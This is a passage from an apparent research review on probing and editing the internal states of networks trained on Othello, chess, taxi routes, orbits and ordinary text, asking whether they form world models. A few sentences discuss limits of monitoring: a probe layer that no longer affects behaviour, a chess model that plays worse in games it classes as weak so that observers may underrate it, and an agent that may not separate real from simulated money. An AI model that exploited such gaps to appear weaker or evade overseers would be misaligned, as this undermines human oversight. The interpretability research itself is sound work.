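None of this shows that the network uses the board. To test that, Li and colleagues changed it while the network was running:

1. They fed the network a partial game and took the activations for the latest move after the fourth layer.
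2. They read the board from these activations with the nonlinear probes and chose one square to change.
3. They calculated a loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading was from the changed board. Then they moved the activations x a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step, and repeated this.
4. They let the network compute the next layer. That layer also draws on unedited information from earlier moves, which partly restores the old board, so they made the same edit again there and at every later layer.
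5. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board.

If the changed board has N legal moves, the N moves to which the network gives the highest probability count as its predictions. The number of errors is the number of legal moves missing from these predictions plus the number of illegal moves among them.

Suppose someone applied this to the position after D3 and C3, changing D4 from white to black. The legal moves would then be B2, B3, E6, F5 and F6. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank B3, C4, E6 and F5 highest, plus some fifth move, and would make two or four errors depending on that fifth move. A network that used the edited board would drop C4 and add B2 and F6.

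Legal play cannot produce this changed board. Black has four discs after the opening move, and White's reply must flip at least one, so Black can't still have four after White has moved. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards it cannot.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no repeated adjustment. For each label a square can have ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), the square's linear probe contains a direction in the activations. To change D4 from "yours" to "mine", they would add the "D4 is mine" direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at every layer. Adding the "empty" direction instead erases the disc.

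| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Repeated adjustment (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board | Repeated adjustment (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

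The result on unreachable boards is the hardest to explain by surface statistics. No game in the training data could have contained these boards, so the network cannot have learned which moves tend to follow them. Yet after the edit, its predictions matched the rules of Othello almost perfectly. These tests also meet the requirement that follows from Salvaggio's reading of the 2021 parrot passage, because they show that the network's output depends on its information about the board.

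Lee and colleagues got close to zero errors even when they changed several squares at once. But they searched for the best edit strength separately for each test position, so the result shows that a suitable edit exists for each position, not that one fixed strength works for all of them.

The network seems to combine its board representation with simpler methods, which fits the reliance on rules of thumb mentioned earlier. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler methods may suffice when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Other researchers have found that versions trained on human games can treat identical boards differently.

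A small network can contain a board state that a probe can decode but the network does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed that their own eight-layer network encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours", then trained smaller networks. The one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from it, about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network. But editing that board state did not change the network's predictions in the expected way. The edits did work in a four-layer network. In the eight-layer network, they had no effect at the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate. A monitor that used the layer with the best probe score would therefore have read a copy of the board that no longer affected the next move.

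### Other rules and other architectures

The result also holds for networks trained on other rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on altered games, including one in which only the outermost trapped discs turn over and one in which trapped discs disappear. Linear probes recovered the board in every case. The same moves can lead to different boards under different rules, so this information can't have come from the list of moves alone. When a single network learned two sets of rules, probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

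They also scrambled the tokens, so that the label for one square stood for another, and trained one network on both normal and scrambled games. The two board codes had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one code, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for codes that they had shuffled at random. When they applied such a rotation to the activations for a normal game, the network predicted the right moves in scrambled tokens. So the arrangement of the board code does not depend on which token stands for which square, though the network may still hold two copies of the code, one for each vocabulary.

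Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven existing language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, some of them hundreds of times larger than Othello-GPT. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6%.

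Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other instead. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and found similarities of 69% to 97% between the mapped activations. For some positions, they also plotted which squares had the most similar codes, and these were often neighbours on the board. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing work, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form cannot connect its symbols to anything.

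These results are good evidence that different architectures can learn legal moves, but they seem to be weaker evidence than the original experiments that models represent the board. Two models can resemble each other because both encode how far the game has gone, or which squares are full, even if neither encodes the colours of the discs. The models in the similarity comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each. On random games, models with that much training chose illegal moves roughly 27% to 38% of the time, so what they shared cannot have been an accurate representation of the board. Even a good map of which squares are neighbours is a structure among symbols, which Bender and Koller would not accept as meaning.

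### Chess and the strength of the players

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was too little data and turned to chess, which has billions of recorded human games, training networks on 16 million of them. The networks read ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, so they also had to learn where each move ends. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

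Each square in chess has 13 possible states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes identified the state correctly for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. The untrained figure is high partly because at least half the squares are always empty. Chess notation also contains more information than a list of Othello moves, since "Nf3" specifies both the piece and its destination, though usually not the square it came from.

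To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The result was less precise than in Othello, and the edit also blurred the positions of some other pieces.

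Human games, unlike random ones, involve players of different strength. The transcripts did not include the players' chess ratings, which summarise how well they play. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations during play. From the normal starting position, this raised the network's score against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead reduced the score to 11.9%.

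The effect was much larger when each game started with 20 random moves. The network then scored only 16.7%, and adding the difference raised its score to 43.2%. Karvonen argues that random openings look like the work of bad players, so the network predicts bad moves. The skill probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of these games as low-skilled.

The network's representation of player skill may be more relevant to monitoring than its representation of the board. The rules of chess don't determine what kind of game the network is continuing, so it has to infer this from evidence. The network played much worse in games that it classed as weak, and an observer who saw only its moves could have mistaken this for a lack of ability.

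### Why board games are a favourable case

The board-game experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next symbol can encode a state that never appears in its input and use that state to make its predictions. This refutes any general argument that training on form can't produce a model of the world in this sense, but it doesn't show that a given language model contains one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses a 2023 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who took the Othello work as evidence that "LLMs build world models" and linked this to understanding. The paper grants that, within Othello, the edits demonstrate a learned board representation that plays a role in prediction. It argues that calling this representation a world model doesn't justify attributing any broader kind of understanding.

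Othello should probably be easier to represent than most of what a language model reads about. The whole state consists of 64 squares with three possible values each, and the network has 512 activations per layer to hold it. The moves determine the board completely, so the network has no uncertainty to represent, unlike with the weather in the diary example or the skill of a chess player. In a story or an office email, the reader often has to guess at the facts, and nobody could list all of them.

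Othello-GPT also has only one task, and every prediction it makes depends on the board. Most words in ordinary text would be just as likely wherever Mia had left the key, so training puts much less pressure on a language model to track it. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that a lot of pressure may be necessary, since their models still chose illegal moves 8% to 17% of the time after training on two million random games. With less data, models first trained on ordinary language often did worse than models trained from scratch. For LLaMA-2 trained on 200,000 games, the error rate was 33% with the language training and 17% without.

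Finally, a short program can compute the correct board for any game, which gives researchers as many labelled examples as they want for training and checking probes. Cao and colleagues' work gives some idea of how much these labels help. With labels, their linear probes accurately separated legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations, and could distinguish whether a move was illegal because the square was full, it trapped no disc, or it was the other player's turn. They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compares this with the usual shift at that stage of legal games. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of eight methods for breaking the activations down into simpler features raised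 this to about 75%. Outside specially built test environments, someone monitoring a general-purpose model is more likely to be working without such labels, with no program to compute what the model's internal state should be.

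## Tests of whether the learned state is a coherent model

The edits to Othello-GPT's board tested one position at a time. A network could pass such tests and still lack a coherent model, for example by encoding the same board differently depending on which moves led to it. To test for coherence, researchers have to compare many situations.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

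Their alternative relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test has to cover more than the next move.

### Compression and distinction

Take a town with six intersections and only one-way streets, where every ride starts at 1 and north is up:

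```
4 → 5 → 6
↑   ↑   ↑
1 → 2 → 3
```

The routes "north, east" and "east, north" both end at 5. Compression measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after routes that end at the same place. The model fails if, for example, it accepts "north" after only one of these two routes.

Distinction measures whether a model tells different places apart. The route "north" ends at intersection 4, and "north, east" ends at intersection 5. East is the only legal next turn from either, so a test of single turns can't separate them. But a taxi can go east twice from 4 and only once from 5, so a model that accepts "east, east" after both routes treats the two intersections as one.

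The distinction measure has two parts, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real differences, such as "east, east", that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences the model implies that are real. If the model accepts "east, north" from 4 but not from 5, precision falls, because that continuation is illegal from both.

A language model gives every possible turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a turn as accepted if its probability is above 1%. To test compression, they take two routes that lead to the same state, generate 30 continuations that the model accepts after one route, and fail the pair if the model rejects any of them after the other.

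### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride lists the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The models did worse on the new measures and on a test that replaced some of their turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The table also includes the two versions of Othello-GPT, which Vafa and colleagues tested in the same way.

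| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

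The model trained on random walks handled occasional detours. But when detours replaced three quarters of its turns, only 74% of its rides were valid. That figure fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that this model's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added a real street whenever a route used one. When a route took an impossible turn, they added whichever false street let the route continue longest. The resulting map has streets labelled northwest that head east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors didn't look like occasional slips.

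In Othello, the model trained on random games passed every test, while the one trained on championship games almost never treated two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Similarly, when Yuan and Søgaard asked their seven models trained on human games for two moves in a row instead of one, error rates rose from 3–14% to 22–37%. Neither comparison separates the kind of data from the amount, since there were well over 100 times as many random games. In the taxi experiment, the kind of data clearly mattered on its own, because the model trained with altered street lengths saw ten times as many rides as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better.

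The same study applied the measures to language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set but rejected it after the other. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

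### A good map and a lost driver

An impossible map could come from a model whose internal map is bad, or from one whose internal map is good but which loses track of its position. The model's routes look much the same in both cases, so *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the model trained on random walks.

Researchers could read the taxi's location from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. They let the taxi arrive at one, then edited the activations to place it at the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was correct for the new location, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used a random intersection's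 code. The model also encoded which streets connect which intersections. Given the activations and a turn, a linear probe could identify the next intersection in 89% of cases, at intersections the probe had not been trained on.

So the model's map was mostly right, but its codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because they are packed into a small part of its activations. The code for the current intersection gets much weaker when a taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. The code for another intersection can then outweigh it, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such positions are rare in training (0.1%) but more common in the test that produced the impossible map (5.4%). Forced detours cause the same problem, because they send the taxi down the least likely turn, which almost always leads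 away from the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that a model can get a low compression score even when it correctly represents two routes as leading to the same place. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. The model lost track of its position later, during the long continuations. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

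As a final check, they strengthened the model's internal representation of the correct intersection after every turn. Rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its location therefore explains much of the model's failure, though compression was still well short of perfect.

In the model trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could decode the taxi's location with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections, and their edits worked reliably at only 15%. Vafa and colleagues' probe had recovered the location from this model 91% of the time, but that figure is an average over positions in rides, so busy intersections may dominate it. The model did encode the direction of the destination, and editing that direction steered the taxi. It seems to have found nearly perfect shortest routes with a usable representation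 of direction but a poor one of location.

Changing what a model is trained to predict can improve coherence on the same rides. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached a compression score of 0.71. Training a model to predict several tokens at once also improved compression and made the model handle detours better, according to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

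### Planets without gravity

A model might also have learned a state but fail to apply it outside its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

The simplest version of the test gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled examples. It then records the labels the model predicts for new sequences, and repeats the procedure with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises by state should give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different states. These criteria are much like compression and distinction, applied to how a model learns.

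In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a sun and a planet, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Finally, they used software to search for a simple formula that matched the transformer's force predictions.

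Vafa and colleagues did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. They conclude that the transformer relied on piecemeal rules that varied with the task.

Orbits can be predicted without calculating forces, which makes the result less surprising. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original set-up made the problem needlessly hard. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, and gave the network no information about which intervals were neighbours. In the trained network, a linear readout recovered coordinates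 from the token codes with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can hardly calculate distances, which it would need to calculate forces.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. In networks given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks given only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks given more positions also predicted better.

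Whether a network has failed therefore depends on which model of the world the tester has in mind. A network that tracks ellipses has learned something real about orbits, and the argument from optimal prediction implies that its training gave it no reason to learn more. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data with a single fixed sun, and did not edit the activations to check whether the networks used what the probes found. They also did not show that the original network had learned ellipses. Their result doesn't support the hope that good prediction alone will lead a network to the underlying laws.

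### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues' Othello models often generalised according to which next moves were legal, and these can be the same on many different boards. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. In the random-label test, their transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

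Grouping boards this way is useful to a network trained only to predict legal moves, and it doesn't show that the network lacks information about the rest of the board. Training on Othello moves also helped the transformer answer new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the Othello training.

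Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping alongside an accurate map in the taxi model trained on random walks. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. The grouping even makes the model more reliable, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal and it can often recover its position.

The grouping could be a problem for an overseer. An agent may need to take the same next step whether it is working with real or simulated money. If training never rewarded the model for distinguishing the two situations, its activations may separate them poorly.

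### A bag of local rules

Vafa and colleagues support their conclusion by citing a 2024 attempt to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT. The evidence from that work indicated that the network probably computes its board with many independent local rules, which the researchers called a bag of heuristics. It could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

One neuron, for instance, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the model's internal board towards showing the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Its response also doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

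The network seems to compute legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the network's layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons mostly track how far the game has progressed.

The transformer architecture may explain why the network doesn't compute the board the way a programmer would. When a transformer processes a move, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the network finishes computing the board in its fifth layer, the first five layers can't use that board when processing the next move. They have to work out the new board from partial results, and quick rules that are usually right are one way to do that.

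The local rules are also rules about discs on squares. They explain how Othello-GPT arrives at its board representation, and editing that representation had already shown that the model uses it. The rules are therefore evidence against a compact, general procedure for playing Othello, but only weak evidence against an internal board.

### Searching for illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for rare failures that average performance can hide. They call a model sound if it never makes an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 small transformers on chess, using three sets of random games, three sets of games between people or chess programs, and four training methods.

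The adversary takes over after ten moves from a training game. It plays White and always chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

None of the 24 networks was sound. One had trained on 10 million random games and made legal moves 99.9% of the time in ordinary play, but the adversary beat it in 97% of 1,000 games. A network trained on 16 million human games lost about 38%, but its advantage shrank in unfamiliar positions. It lost 67% of games that began with 20 random moves and 86% of those that began with 60.

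These rates are per game, and a single error counts as a loss. More than half of the losses by the network trained on random games came from wrongly predicting the end of the game rather than from an illegal move. Many networks also became unreliable once games exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. This suggests that they relied partly on game length, which should not affect how the pieces move.

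In chess, training on more games made the networks more robust, whatever the source of the games. With 500,000 games each, the network trained on random games failed 95% of the time against an opponent playing random legal moves, and the one trained on high-quality human games failed 82% of the time. The championship Othello network's poor performance may therefore be due in good part to how few games it was trained on.

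Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board their probes recovered had little effect on the networks' moves. An attack designed to confuse the probe was weak, and training networks to report the board made them barely more robust, even though it made the probes almost perfect. However, the probes read the board only from the last layer, and edits that late in Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network had no effect. The chess networks may likewise have used a board in an earlier layer.

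### Two readings of the failures

A sceptic can take these results as support for the mechanism claim, that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences from its training data. The program finds the shortest route across Manhattan, but fails on almost a third of trips when one turn in a hundred is changed. It looks as if it relies on familiar sequences, because its errors appear in situations the training data don't cover.

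On the other reading, a network can have a world model even if that model is patchy. Most people who can find their way around a city would draw a bad map of it and can get lost when a few streets are closed, but we don't conclude that they navigate by remembering strings of turns. Instead of asking whether a network has a world model, Beckmann and colleagues would ask about its separate abilities, such as representing streets, tracking its position and heading for its destination.

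This reading can explain away any failure, because every error can count as another patch. It is useful only if it predicts results that we would not expect from a model relying on familiar sequences.

One such prediction is that correcting the encoded state should correct the behaviour. If a network only continued familiar sequences, correcting its encoded position would not help. In the taxi model trained on random walks, this correction prevented illegal turns in about two thirds of the rides that would otherwise have had them. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent during an adversarial chess game.

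A network with a coherent model should also make coherent errors, so when it represents the wrong state, its moves should still be legal in that state. Beckmann and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the taxi model's illegal turns to this kind of error. In another 29%, the signal was so degraded that the strongest competing code had almost nothing in common with the correct one. The chess evidence is less favourable. When the attack on the probe caused the network trained on 16 million human games to make an illegal move, that move was legal on the board decoded by the probe only 19% of the time. But this result again depends on a probe of the last layer.

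Finally, a coherent model should have little trouble when an unfamiliar route leads to a familiar state. Othello-GPT passes this test when trained on random games but fails it when trained on championship games. Random openings in chess are a less useful test because they usually lead to unfamiliar boards as well.

The answer therefore seems to differ between networks. The strong reading of the mechanism claim, that prediction relies on co-occurrence alone, is false of the taxi model trained on random walks and of Othello-GPT trained on random games. It is much closer to true of the networks trained on shortest routes and championship games, although even the shortest-route network has its compass. Human text is probably more like championship games than random ones, because people write for a purpose and produce only a tiny share of the possible sequences. But general language models train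 on far more data than these networks did, and the chess results suggest that more data can make up for some of the difference.

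## Maps and dates decoded from general language models

The board-game networks were trained only on game moves. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world-state representation in Llama-2, a family of general language models trained on ordinary text. They asked whether such models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world, and concluded that the evidence favours the second. They also took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map of the world.

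### Reading coordinates from names

They ran 39,585 place names, such as "Caspian Sea", and the names of 37,539 historical figures, such as "Cleopatra", through the models. They trained linear probes on the activations at each name's last token to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died, and tested the probes on new names.

The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of their total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect predictor scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

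Linear probes on the smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death, and those on the largest scored 0.91 and 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, probes on the largest model scored only 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict approximate coordinates even if the model represented only which country each place is in. Suppose the model has one feature per country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe could compute latitude as 46 × France + 36 × Japan and so on, which gives every French place the latitude of central France. The probe would have learned where the countries are from its training labels.

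Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted the probe with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, still much better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, since the model could also have features for larger regions that cross borders.

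### The same map from fixed word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Researchers had recovered rough maps from word co-occurrence long before Llama-2. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time, though the larger models did best. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the models' small size.

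*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the Llama-2 analysis on the same places and people, using static word embeddings instead of activations. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the embedding.

An average doesn't distinguish between places with the same name, such as the several called London, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec. It has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the test items that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B and was trained on less text.

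| Source of the prediction | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Deaths: R² | Deaths: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
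| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on years of death. But their median error on places is 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's 758 km. The two measures can differ because R² squares each error, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions.

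Barenholtz points out that the article vectors have an unfair advantage because each is already tied to a particular place or person, while a language model has to work out which one is meant from the name. The place names also come from Wikipedia. The result shows that fixed associations can produce most of the probe's accuracy once each name is matched to the right place or person. But averaged word vectors ignore word order and context, so they probably understate what associations can do.

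Barenholtz found a similar overlap for published claims that language models represent pain and emotions. Averaged word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls, and often identified the emotion in stories written to avoid naming it.

### How word counts come to contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this works. Static embeddings summarise a table of scores for pairs of words. Each score is roughly log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs. The theory assumes that for place names the score depends only on the distance between the places.

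Suppose three towns lie along a road, and a table gives a score of 1 for each town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the two end towns. An embedding breaks this table into its main patterns (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). One pattern is (1, 0, −1), with strength 0.75. Scaling it to length one and multiplying by √0.75 gives the towns the values 0.61, 0 and −0.61. These are their positions along the road, up to scale, although the table contains no positions.

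With many towns, the patterns become waves along the road, and the slowest waves are the strongest. A linear probe can approximate a town's position by adding up a few of these slow waves. Karkada and colleagues found similar slow waves across the map of the United States in both word embeddings and a large language model's activations.

The map doesn't depend on places appearing together in the text. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after every co-occurrence of two month names was deleted from the table, because words like "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August". Many words vary in frequency with the season, and together they fix the order of the months. Barenholtz found something similar for longitude. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places had vectors closer to American universities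 such as "purdue".

Barenholtz treats associations between words as an alternative to a model of the world, whereas Karkada and colleagues write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding", for example by arranging colours in a wheel. They agree on most of the facts, so part of the disagreement is over whether an arrangement inherited from word counts should be called a "map". The world shapes those counts, but a novel can too. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study that found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

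### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations might also achieve. A predictor that is given each place's true country and guesses that country's average position has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One that is given each person's century has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

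This pattern is partly a result of using R². If countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude, almost any gain in R² has to come from placing countries better, and even a model with an excellent map would show the same pattern. The order of places within a country is more informative. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-2, the correlation was 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 for the article vectors. No method ordered deaths well within centuries, where correlations were at most 0.14.

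These figures may understate what Llama-2 encodes about places, because a probe trained on the whole world gains most by getting countries right. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what averaged word vectors could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 seems to encode some geography within countries that averaged word vectors don't. The same procedure left almost nothing for dates within a century (0.03).

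Barenholtz also tried leaving out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out single countries. Every method did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median error in longitude for the Americas was about 152 degrees. With whole periods of history left out, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors all scored below zero.

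A model with a usable map might still fail the continent test. A probe must learn to convert the model's internal coordinates into degrees. If those coordinates are waves, as Karkada and colleagues theorize, a conversion that works on four continents may be badly wrong on the fifth. The failure does show that the activations contain no simple latitude and longitude that a linear probe can learn from one part of the world and apply to another.

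### Random labels and random networks

Testing a probe on static embeddings shows whether word associations could explain its success. Two older controls test whether the probe learned the task itself instead of reading information already in the network, and whether the network's training contributed to the probe's success.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could help with this second task only by identifying the word, so any success came from the probe memorising each word's label. They call the difference between the probes' accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones selectivity.

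On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could have learned nearly any labelling.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

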